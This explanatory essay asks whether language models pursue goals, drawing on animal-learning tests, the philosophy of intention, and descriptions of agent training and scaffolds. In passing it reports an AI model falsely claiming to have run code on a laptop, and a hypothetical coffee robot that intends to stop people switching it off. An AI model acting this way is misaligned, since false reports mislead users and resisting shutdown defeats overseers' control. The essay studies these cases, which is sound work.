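# Can a language model pursue goals? Wanting a result and carrying out the steps to reach it

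## What does it mean to have a goal?

A goal is a result that a person, an animal or possibly a machine wants to bring about. Philosophers and biologists have argued for decades over which creatures and devices have goals, and language models have revived the argument. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks, and engineers then connect it to web browsers, code interpreters and other tools. If a user asks such a system for a cheap flight, it may open several websites, find that one is down, try another and report a fare. This looks like the pursuit of a goal, but whether it is depends on how strictly we define "goal".

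In ordinary use, having a goal means wanting a result and doing what leads to it. In a thin sense of "want", a system wants a result if it selects and carries out steps because they lead to that result. A woman who wants a cup of coffee has a goal in this sense. She fills the kettle, finds the coffee tin empty, walks to the shop to buy more, and brews a cup. She goes to the shop only because she needs coffee, and would have stayed home if the tin had been full.

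Psychologists use a separate term, *purpose in life*, for something much larger than a goal. McKnight and Kashdan define it as "a central, self-organizing life aim" that stimulates a person's goals and gives a sense of meaning, as cited in *The 5Cs of Positive Youth Development, Purpose in Life, Hope, and Well-Being*, a study of young adults in Malaysia. *Trajectories and predictors of adolescent purpose development in self-driven learning* distinguishes a goal such as becoming a doctor, which is concrete and can be completed, from a purpose such as helping people, which is abstract and has no fixed end. McKnight and Kashdan also hold, as *Improving Health Outcomes and Serving Wider Society* reports, that people can live in good health with no sense of purpose. So although a purpose organises goals, a person can have goals without one. The woman with the kettle wants coffee whether she has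 a calling as a nurse or no idea what her life is for. For the same reason, showing that a language model lacks a purpose in life would not show that it lacks goals.

### From a rolling stone to a hungry rat

A stone rolling downhill can reach the bottom from many starting points. Philosophers of biology have worried about a similar case, a marble in a bowl, because it comes close to meeting the classic criteria for having a goal. Ernest Nagel, writing in the 1970s, named two of these criteria. Plasticity means that a system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and persistence means that it compensates for disturbances. The marble rolls to the base from anywhere on the rim and returns there after a nudge. Nagel added a further, rather obscure condition to exclude such cases. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, judges that definitions of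 this kind still fail, because none can exclude the marble, identify a single goal for each process, and allow for unreachable goals all at once. (A salmon may swim for its home stream after the stream has dried up.) Still, the marble fairly clearly lacks anything that favours one movement over another because of where the movement leads. The stone lacks this too, so a ridge across the slope will stop it.

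A thermostat has something like a goal. It compares the temperature of the room with a set point, starts the boiler when the room is too cold and stops it when the room is warm enough. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) bases its account of purpose on this sort of control. In that account, a clock serves its owner's purpose without moving towards any final condition, and a gun can fire at random as easily as at a target. A target-seeking torpedo is different, because signals from the target correct its course as it travels. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the remaining distance from the goal controls what the machine does next. A goal specifies the result but leaves open the movements that produce it. The paper gives the example of a person who lifts a glass of water to drink, who selects the purpose but not the particular muscle contractions.

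Still, the thermostat is a very poor example of something with a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose essay *True Believers* (1981) made it a standard example, granted it half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler, then took most of them back. It has no concept of heat, and the same mechanism, connected to other inputs and outputs, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagined a thermostat that could also see people shivering, hear complaints about the cold, work out that Winnipeg in December is probably chilly, buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition would make the device suitable for fewer other jobs, until it made little sense to describe its internal states as being about anything except the warmth of this room. The ordinary thermostat has only one measurement and one switch, and if the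 boiler breaks, it keeps signaling for heat.

Animals are a harder case, because much of what they do is habit. A person who flicks a light switch during a power cut, knowing the power is off, is acting out of habit and not trying to light the room. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) explains the devaluation test, which psychologists use to distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food pellets. Separately, they give it the same pellets followed by an injection that makes it ill, so that it comes to dislike them. They then return the rat to the lever and count its presses, but deliver no pellets, so the rat cannot learn during the test that pressing now brings something unpleasant. If it presses much less, it must be combining two things it learned separately: that the lever produces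 pellets, and that it no longer wants them. If it keeps pressing for food it would refuse to eat, the pressing is a habit.

Practice tends to turn goal-directed actions into habits, though the amount of practice is not the only factor. Bouton notes that around 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when the lever is available for long stretches. In experiments from Bouton's own laboratory, where pellets came only during a 30-second tone, rats were still working for the pellet after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. About half of those tones had brought no food. When every tone brought at least one pellet, the pressing became a habit. Bouton's explanation is that an animal pays less attention to what it is doing once it can count on the reward. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a gentler version of the test. The researchers let mice fill up for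 45 minutes on either the flavour of liquid food they had worked for or a different one. Mice with little training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for. Since the mice ate as much of the other flavour, fullness alone does not explain the drop.

The lever press looks the same in both cases. The cases differ in whether the result's current value affects the behaviour, and an observer can find that out only by changing the value.

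A thought experiment from debates on AI safety involves a kitchen blender. Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to chop apples. But if one ejected the oranges someone had put in it, went to the larder for apples and found itself a power socket, people would start to talk about what it wanted. They would do so because of how it dealt with obstacles, whatever they thought was going on in its motor. Some writers hold that any system able to complete long and difficult tasks must have wants in this sense.

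Getting around obstacles can also give a false impression of planning. Okasha cites the *Portia* spider, which takes detours around barriers to reach its prey. The spider seems to survey the terrain before it sets off, and it keeps going while the prey is out of sight, which looks a lot like planning. But experiments showed that it follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision. In its usual surroundings, this rule happens to trace the most direct route.

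### Four working marks

No one test, then, will do. The cases suggest four working marks of goal pursuit. The list is a synthesis drawn from them, and no single author proposes it:

1. The system chooses its steps because they lead to the result.
2. The steps change when circumstances change.
3. The system puts the ability it has to use.
4. The effort stops once the result is secure.

The most important word in the first of these is "because." Anthony Dickinson, a psychologist who studies animal learning, set two conditions that help clarify it, and Okasha discusses both. Dickinson counts an action as goal-directed if it responds both to whether the animal currently wants the outcome and to whether the action really produces it. The second condition means that when an experimenter moves the reward from one lever to another, the animal should be able to learn to switch levers. Okasha finds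 this condition too strict for animals in general, since a creature might act on something like a desire without being able to learn any new pattern of cause and effect. But the condition seems fair for a system that receives its tasks in language and can read about their causes.

Nagel used the word "plasticity" for changing the steps to suit the circumstances, as the woman does on her walk to the shop. Plasticity on its own is weak evidence of a goal, as the spider example shows. It is stronger evidence when no ready-made rule could have covered the change in circumstances.

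Ability belongs on the list because success and failure are poor guides to what a system wants unless we know what it could do. A beginner who loses every game of chess may want to win as much as any grandmaster, and a grandmaster may lose on purpose. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make a similar point with a stone that is said to want cheese. The stone cannot move, so it is already doing the best it can, and a careless measure would give it a perfect score for pursuing cheese. A mouse wandering in a maze with no cheese raises the same difficulty, because wandering is as good a strategy there as any other.

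The biologist Ernst Mayr defined a goal-directed process partly by the fact that it stops when it reaches its endpoint. This definition needs a small change for goals that involve keeping something steady. The body always has to keep the water content of the blood near 90 per cent, but it stops making corrections while the level is right. If a system books a table and then keeps booking more, getting one table was not its goal.

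These marks come in degrees, and people often fall short of them. Okasha points out that people pursue a goal for a while and drop it, or change their minds when the first attempt fails. Someone who gives up on getting coffee because it has started to rain did want coffee. Erratic behaviour is therefore stronger evidence that a goal was unsteady than that there was no goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise the deeper objection that the same behaviour fits many slightly different goals. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece or any cheese, perhaps including cream cheese. It may want to eat now, to claim the cheese and eat later, or only to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. This is a good argument against reading a single, exact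 goal off behaviour. It seems less damaging to the claim that the mouse has a goal, because people's goals are inexact too. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and hears the waiter ask how many. The customer had no number in mind, but certainly wanted beans. Goals are usually imprecise, and experiments can narrow them, for example by swapping the cheese for olives, without ever pinning them down exactly.

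### Which goal, and which system

The word "goal" can mean three things when applied to language models, and they are easy to confuse. The *training objective* is the quantity that training adjusts the network to improve, such as the accuracy of its predictions or a numerical reward for good answers. A *given goal* is one that somebody states in the model's instructions, such as finding a cheap flight or getting a program to run. A *goal of the model's own* is a result that the model tends to bring about although nobody told it to.

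The difference between a training objective and a goal has a parallel in biology. Freshwater plankton rise and sink over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant, which experimenters can establish with lamps, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha says the benefit is more likely the avoidance of predators, but keeps Wright's point that natural selection favoured the movement for one effect while the plankton steer by another that accompanies it. A network that training has shaped to earn reward may likewise steer by something other than reward, or by nothing in particular. The training objective describes the process that produced the network, which leaves open what the finished network pursues.

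A model that looks up an airline's telephone number in order to book a flight is pursuing a result that nobody mentioned, but only for the sake of the booking. Getting the number is therefore a *subgoal*, and not evidence that the model has a goal of its own. Nor is every regular tendency a goal. Suppose a model lengthens every text it edits, whatever the editor asks for. If it stops as soon as someone sets a word limit, the tendency looks like the rat's habit, or something less. If it keeps finding new ways around the limit as each one is blocked, there is a case for saying that it wants the texts to be long.

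The answer also depends on which system the question is about. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, starts from what he calls the bare-bones model, a mathematical function that takes in a sequence of tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. The function does nothing by itself. To build a chatbot, engineers put it in a loop that draws one token after another until the reply is complete, and put that loop inside a larger one that alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Shanahan then turns to more elaborate systems, first those that take in images, then those that retrieve web pages or run code, and finally those that control a robot or an avatar.

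Shanahan writes about belief, and he is cautious about the lower rungs because people learned to use the word for creatures that can check whether the pot is full and then adjust what they do. This reason applies at least as well to goals, since a function that returns probabilities cannot find out that the coffee tin is empty. An *agent* can, because it is a language model running in a loop in which it acts through tools, observes the results and acts again. The ordinary software that runs the loop, stores notes and connects the tools is the *scaffold*. The agent as a whole might have a goal even if the bare model inside it has none. The philosopher David Chalmers makes a finer distinction. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that what people talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than as the abstract model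 or the hardware. On that view, two conversations with the same model could involve two entities with different goals.

### The intentional stance, and what it leaves open

Much of the discussion of machines and their goals goes back to Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. One can also predict a thing's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, or by assuming that it will do what it was designed to do, as people do with alarm clocks. But people use the intentional stance to predict one another, and it is the only practical way to play against a chess computer. For example, a player can expect the machine to leave a knight alone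 if taking it would lose the machine a rook. The stance can be applied to anything, even a lectern, which could be described as a rational agent whose one desire is to stay where it is, but Dennett replies that this description yields no prediction we didn't already have. Anyone can adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact about the system.

According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), ascribing beliefs to a language model often helps in practice, but these beliefs are less stable than those of a person or an animal and depend far more on context. Changing a few sentences in the prompt can alter them, and it is then hard to tell whether the model has changed its view of the situation or taken on a role. Goals are presumably similar, so a claim that a model has a goal should state the circumstances in which it holds.

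None of this settles whether a system with goals is conscious. The thin sense of wanting concerns what a system does and why, not how anything feels. Some philosophers think desire itself is little more than this. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites Robert Stalnaker's definition of a desire as a disposition to act in ways that would probably bring about the desired thing if the agent's beliefs were true. Others think desire requires more, and Chalmers has proposed a way to proceed while the question remains open. As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers uses the behavioural definition for a new term, "quasi-desire", without claiming that quasi-desires are real desires. Congdon's example is that Claude, Anthropic's model, seems to quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

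Looking inside the system would not settle the question either. Okasha suspects that goal-directed processes, if they have anything in common, share an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. But he adds that such a representation need not be conscious. Cognitive scientists routinely ascribe representations to parts of the brain whose workings we are never aware of.

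## How does a system that predicts text come to act towards a result?

An agent that books flights started out as a network trained to continue documents. Training adjusts the network's probabilities for the next token, written p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), to make the token that actually came next more likely. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that predicting what comes next is not a goal. That seems right for this stage, because the network's predictions don't change anything outside it. But people wrote most of the documents, and they usually wanted something when they wrote them.

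### Predicting people who want things

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an example in which a version of GPT-3 continues a story. Lou leaves a lunchbox in the freezer at work, and Syd, who forgot to pack lunch, eats what is in it. In the model's continuation, Syd refills the box from the vending machine so that Lou won't notice. Many other sentences would have been grammatical, but this one is a good guess because it fits what Syd wants and could do about it. A network that takes account of both will predict such stories better than one that doesn't.

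Andreas generalizes from cases like this. He assumes that writers form intentions from their beliefs about the world and their desires for how it should be, and that these intentions produce the text. The network is trained only on the text, but if it can infer the writer's likely beliefs and desires from the first half of a document, it has a better chance of predicting the second half. Andreas therefore claims that language models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of what a writer or character believes, wants and intends, and that these representations shape the text that follows much as the real beliefs and desires would have.

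Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them without labelling who wrote each one. From the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89 per cent of its output fitted that type. The network could therefore imitate an author with consistent beliefs without having a consistent view overall.

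Real documents are much messier, but something similar seems to work for goals. Andreas cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who wrote questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38 per cent of the model's answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully and wanted to be truthful. It fell below 20 per cent when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained facts relevant to the questions, so the difference presumably came from the kind of person whose answers the model was predicting.

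Later researchers use the term *personas* for the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains that because personas are consistent, inferring them makes a speaker's text easier to predict. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions corresponding to character traits are present in the open model OLMo-3 within the first 0.22 per cent of this prediction training, and that researchers can still use them to steer the fully trained model. A trait is not yet a goal, however, since a generous character might want any number of things.

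### Making the request govern the reply

Developers call a network that has just finished this stage a *base model*. It can imitate almost anyone, which makes it an awkward assistant. If someone types "book me a room", it may well continue with another request, or with the rest of a phrasebook. Even finished models continue the text instead of answering when the usual conversation format is missing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the words "Please write me a poem about cats." It continued with the closing lines of a file from a programming notebook, as if the request were a piece of stored text.

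One remedy is to put sample conversations in front of the request. In a 2021 experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, fourteen examples of a helpful assistant were enough to make a base model act as a rudimentary assistant. Developers now use further training instead. They collect conversations in which the reply does what the user asked, and train the network to predict the reply. The requests vary widely, from a poem to a proof to a recipe for four without onions, and the conversations have very little in common except that the reply does what the request asks. The network can therefore predict well only if the result stated in the request governs what it writes. Developers then usually score alternative replies and train the network to favor the better ones.

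In Andreas's terms, a base model has to infer the writer's desires from context. This training fixes those desires in advance, by making the writer an assistant who wants whatever the user has just asked for. Marks and colleagues defend a similar view, that prediction training teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training picks out and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant.

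Instruction training of this sort only teaches a model to give one reply to one prompt. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls the resulting systems "static conditional generators". A model can answer "how do I find a rehearsal room?" well without booking one, and learning to write such answers does little to teach it what to do when the first room is taken.

### Rewarding whatever gets there

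Developers train a model to act towards a result with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens what it did in the attempts that scored well. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) gives the usual formal description. The agent receives an instruction, writes some reasoning and takes an action. The environment changes and returns an observation, and the agent acts again. After N turns, the environment gives a single reward between 0 and 1, based on how much of the task the agent completed.

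A common way to use that number is to compare attempts at the same task. The Chinese model GLM-5 learned mathematics and coding problems partly in this way, with 32 attempts per problem, as *GLM-5* (2026) reports. Each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 8 of the 32 attempts succeed and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes every token of the successful attempts more probable and every token of the failures less probable. This is crude, since a successful attempt may include wasted steps and a failed one may include good ideas. But over many thousands of attempts, useful steps turn up in successes more often than useless ones do, so they become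 more probable without anyone having to specify them. GLM-5 was then trained as an agent on more than 10,000 real software engineering problems, command-line tasks and difficult web searches, all with results that a computer could check.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that this training improved a small model's choices mainly after a mistake. They put the model, before and after training, into identical situations and compared the next action. The trained version chose better in only 46.8 per cent of situations in a programming task and 42.8 per cent in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison, the trained version chose better about two times in three. From such positions, it went on to finish FrozenLake 51.3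 per cent of the time, against 38.6 per cent for the untrained version, and the programming task 38.5 per cent of the time, against 22.9 per cent.

The untrained version also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained version's individual actions, but it was much less likely to combine them into a successful attempt. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, the advantage of training shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. The results come from modest benchmarks and may not carry over in detail to the largest systems. Still, they make sense, because a reward given only at the end reinforces any attempt that succeeds, including one that recovers from a mistake. Such recovery compensates for a disturbance, which is what Nagel meant by persistence.

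The reward is also only as accurate as the check that determines it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that if the training tasks use an out-of-date copy of the web, the reward favours an agent that confidently retrieves an outdated fact. So this kind of training produces a tendency to reach whatever result passes the check, which usually overlaps with what the developers intended.

In practice, the stages are less tidy. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the influential reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through imitation, reinforcement, imitation again and then more reinforcement, with each round supplying material for the next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different process for R1's successor, in which separate specialists were each trained by imitation and then by reinforcement before a final stage of distillation, where one model learns from the output of others.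 GLM-5's imitation stage already included recordings of agents at work. Its developers left the agents' mistakes in the recordings but did not train the network to reproduce them, so that it could learn to correct errors without learning to make them.

### The agent loop

After all this training, the network still produces text. A simple loop turns that text into action, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one used by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The scaffold combines general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the computer it is running on and the user's request into a prompt. The model responds with some reasoning and then either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and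 sends everything back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a message for the user and requests no further tools.

A command to list files is a string of characters like any other. It becomes an action because engineers programmed the scaffold to carry it out.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so Codex resends the whole history each time. The user's goal continues to have an effect because its words are still in the prompt. When the history grows too long for the model to take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Many scaffolds also keep notes in files that the agent can reread. A condition that drops out of both the history and the notes can no longer affect what the agent does, and records of long tasks show that agents often lose track of a goal.

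Suppose the secretary of a choir asks an agent to book a rehearsal room for Thursday from 7 to 9 pm. The room must hold 30 people, have a piano and cost no more than £80 in total. The agent has a search engine, a web browser and a file for notes.

1. The model copies the request into the notes and searches for local rooms with a piano. The search returns a library, a church hall and an arts centre.
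2. It opens the library's page. The room holds 18, so the model crosses the library off.
3. It opens the page for the church hall, which holds 60, has an upright piano and costs £25 an hour. The hall meets all three conditions.
4. It fills in the hall's booking form. The website rejects the booking, because a karate class has the hall until 8.
5. The model considers an 8 o'clock start, but the secretary fixed the time, so it returns to its list. The arts centre has a studio for 40 people at £35 an hour. The page doesn't mention a piano.
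6. The model holds off booking and looks for the centre's equipment list, which includes a piano in the studio.
7. It books the studio, receives a confirmation number and adds it to the notes.

The model then writes to the secretary with the address and the price, and the loop ends.

Nobody mentioned an equipment list, but the model looked for one because it still had a condition to check. It would have had no reason to look if the secretary had wanted the studio for a lecture. After the booking was rejected, the model tried different steps to meet the same conditions. Training and the loop together make this pattern possible, though an agent could go wrong at any of these points, for instance by accepting the 8 o'clock start.

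### Taking the parts away

Language, knowledge and tools each do something different here, which is easiest to see by removing them one at a time.

Without language, the secretary would have to express the goal as a number for a machine to increase, which is hard to do correctly. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a 2017 experiment in which researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over instead. With language, the secretary can specify the piano, the price and the number of singers in one request, and change any of them by writing another sentence. The agent also uses language to carry its plan from one turn to the next, and to find out that a karate class is the problem with the church hall.

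An agent with language but no knowledge of the world could parse the request and compare 18 with 30, but it would have no reason to think that an arts centre might own a piano, or that a web page can leave out something the building contains. An agent needs this knowledge to work out which steps lead to a result and to recognise when a step is no longer useful. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an older kind of agent that researchers trained to open chests where keys were scarce. When it was moved to a place with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an agent built on a language model would collect only as many as it needed, because the model has learned what keys are for.

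That knowledge can be patchier than a model's fluency suggests. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but its performance collapsed when researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, and the street map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible roads. An agent that can look things up is partly protected against this, since it can correct a wrong guess about the church hall by reading a page about it.

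Without tools, the model could write the secretary a sensible plan, or it could falsely claim to have booked the hall. Marks and colleagues mention a similar case, in which OpenAI's model o3 sometimes reported running code on its own MacBook Pro, which did not exist. Observing results matters as much as acting. An agent that could submit forms but not see the response would have sent one to the church hall and announced success, and the thirty singers would have arrived to find a karate class there.

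### Goals written down as sentences

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini described an early version of this arrangement, which they called the *language agent*. It consists of a language model, one or more files that record the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences, and a program that determines how each kind of sentence is used. The program has the model summarise what the agent observes and adds the summary to the beliefs. It then gives the model the relevant beliefs and desires and has it write a plan, which determines what the agent does.

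In 2023, Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are controlled by a language model. Each resident has a written backstory with a job, relationships and goals. The program records what each resident observes, has the model score how important each memory is, and regularly has it draw broader conclusions about the resident's values and relationships. Each day the model uses the backstory, memories and conclusions to write a plan for the resident, and it revises the plan when something happens. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for their votes. By evening, other residents were discussing his chances.

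Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who hold that such agents have real beliefs and desires, saw two great advantages in the design. Anyone can learn what the agent wants by opening a file. And since its goal is written as a sentence, nobody has to find a mathematical reward that captures it, which should prevent failures like the upside-down Lego, where an agent earns the reward without doing what its designers intended.

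Agents in 2026 still take their goals as sentences, so that part of the description still holds, but the rest of the design has changed. In Smallville the program determined when to reflect and when to plan, and called a general-purpose model for each small task. Codex gives its model a tool for updating a plan and lets the model choose when to use it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were reassured that the model inside a language agent received no information that its output was driving an agent. A Codex prompt describes the tools, the folders in which the model may write and the circumstances in which it must ask permission, so the model now has most of this information.

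The files have also become harder to read. Bolin explains that Codex passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it as a short readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decode. When the history gets too long, the shortened version includes another encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation. A user can still read the request, the commands and their output, but some of what connects them is now encrypted.

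The change in training probably matters most. A model like GLM-5 has been through thousands of rewarded tasks before any user gives it a goal, and its developers trained it to reason before each tool call and to keep that reasoning across turns. The goal sentence was supposed to replace a mathematical reward, but developers now use such a reward in training, where it shapes how the model interprets the sentence and what it counts as finishing the job. But this training also made agents much more capable. In 2022 Andreas thought that long-term memory and planning would require new kinds of model, because the models of the time could take in only a few thousand tokens and had a fixed amount of computation for each one. GLM-5 takes in about 200,000 tokens, scaffolds store its notes, and it does much of its planning in written reasoning.

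### Whose goal is it?

The scaffold manages the file containing the words "hold 30 people, have a piano", but it would handle a list of random numbers in the same way, so it would be odd to conclude that it wants a room. The model is a better candidate because it turns the words into a search and the search into a booking. But the same network may be writing tax advice and debugging software for other people at the same time, and it retains nothing about the choir between calls. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly holds that a language model that only answers single prompts has no persistent goals.

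That leaves the whole running system, which seems to be the right answer for given goals. No single part of a thermostat keeps a room warm by itself either. Van Duijn and colleagues compare an agent's stored notes with an old example from the philosophy of mind, a notebook that its owner consults so reliably that it serves as memory. They add that a capacity missing from a bare model can appear once it has a scaffold. For example, in the cooperative card game Hanabi, explicit steps for reasoning and checking turned failed coordination into reasonable play. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a study which found that small changes to a scaffold can reorder a ranking of models by how well they use tools, so a score for goal pursuit measures the model and scaffold together.

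The boundary between the model and its scaffold is also becoming less clear. *MLExpert* (2026) mentions a system called Ornith-1.5, in which reinforcement learning improves the model's solutions and how the scaffold is built at the same time.

If conversation training picks out a character, the goal might belong to that character and not to the network that produces it, just as revenge is Hamlet's aim and not the actor's. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In between, the network has some limited machinery for choosing which character to play, and that machinery might serve a goal that none of the characters has.

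Marks and colleagues report one experiment that is evidence against the simplest version of the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and a harmful request, which it tends to avoid. The model only had to predict how the coin landed. It gave a probability of 88 per cent to the side that meant the puzzle and 1 per cent to the other. A similar bias appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the base model stayed near even odds. The Assistant's preferences affected the prediction even though the message was the user's. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence so far is enough to decide between the views, and the bias could also be a side effect of training that has little to do with aims.

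For the choir it makes no difference, because the room gets booked either way. It matters more for goals that nobody assigned. A tendency that appears with one scaffold and vanishes with the next belongs to that particular combination of parts, while one that persists across scaffolds, whatever the instructions, is much more plausibly the model's own.

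## How can behaviour show which result a model is after?

The agent that booked the arts centre studio got the choir a room with a piano. It also spent £70, kept everyone else out of the studio on Thursday evening and perhaps added the secretary to a mailing list. Only the first of these results looks like something the agent was after, but we can't explain the difference from a list of what happened. Researchers have instead asked what an agent would have done if a result would have happened anyway, and how well a supposed goal predicts its choices.

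### If the result came for free

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Suppose an agent takes an action that causes some outcome. The agent intended that outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been certain to cause the outcome.

In their first example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob and the garage 2, so that burning it gains him 8 and leaving it alone gains him nothing. If the insurer were certain to pay either way, Bob would do better to leave the garage alone, gaining 10 instead of 8, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to burn either way, he would still gain 8 by setting the fire and nothing by leaving the garage alone, so he did not intend to destroy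 the car.

This doesn't make Bob innocent. Lawyers say a person has indirect intent when she knowingly causes an almost certain side effect. Ward and colleagues leave that notion out because they are looking for the reasons for an action. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a legal test that supposes the effect is absent, rather than guaranteed. A person intends an effect if she would regard her action as a failure without it. Bob would regard the fire as a failure if it brought no payout, but not if it spared the car.

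The definition also covers subgoals. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. It could skip getting the beans if they were already in the machine, so under the definition it intends to get them. By the same reasoning, it intends to stay switched on, although nobody gave it that goal and it needs to stay on only until the coffee arrives.

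Whether an agent intends a result depends on what the agent believes about the world. Ward and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is nervous, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend this death, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

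The simple definition fails when people act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. The gift costs her 5 and each benefit is worth 4, so giving leaves her 7 better off. If she were certain of the tax deduction anyway, keeping the money would be worth only 4. She would still give, and the simple definition would wrongly imply that she didn't intend to get the deduction. If she were certain of any two benefits, keeping the money would be worth 8, and she would keep it. Ward and colleagues therefore let the guarantee cover a set of outcomes, and count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set that is enough to change the choice and contains nothing unnecessary. All three benefits count as intended under this definition. The charity's newsletter, which Alice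 also receives, does not, because any set that changes her choice with the newsletter also changes it without the newsletter.

The other complication is chance. A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield, but some signals never arrive, and a submarine that hears nothing picks a direction at random. If it picks the minefield, the spy has got what he wanted without intentionally causing it. The full definition therefore applies the guarantee only in the circumstances where the action made a difference. Ward and colleagues prove that, under this definition, an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would have been the same whatever it did. Under an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which lacked this property, a video recommender could intend a user to fall asleep with the app running just because that would be the best result for the recommender.

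Ward and colleagues give a second version for behaviour, because an observer can't look up what an agent would find just as good. The experimenter guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. This makes the agent's work towards the outcome unnecessary, whereas the devaluation test for rats made the outcome itself, food, worthless. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent makes the best possible choice after every change to its situation and departs from its usual behaviour only when it gains from it. No language model meets these conditions exactly.

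The test gives a sensible answer for an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the far right, so it was evidently not going there to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was, and had no reason to continue once they had it.

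### Bananas, ambulances and insider trading

Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, then a leading model. They told it to get the user to say "banana" once, and had the user ask what to have for breakfast. GPT-4 suggested a long yellow fruit that people put in smoothies and invited the user to guess. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that it was a great choice and dropped the hints. When the question mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 praised apples and then brought up a tropical fruit that monkeys love. This rules out the possibility that mentioning any fruit would have ended the hints.

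In another version, the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, steered the user towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, towards "banana". It also changed its advice in a case where nobody had given it an explicit goal. It told a user who feared a heart attack to call for emergency help instead of chewing aspirin, but recommended the aspirin when the user said an ambulance was already on the way.

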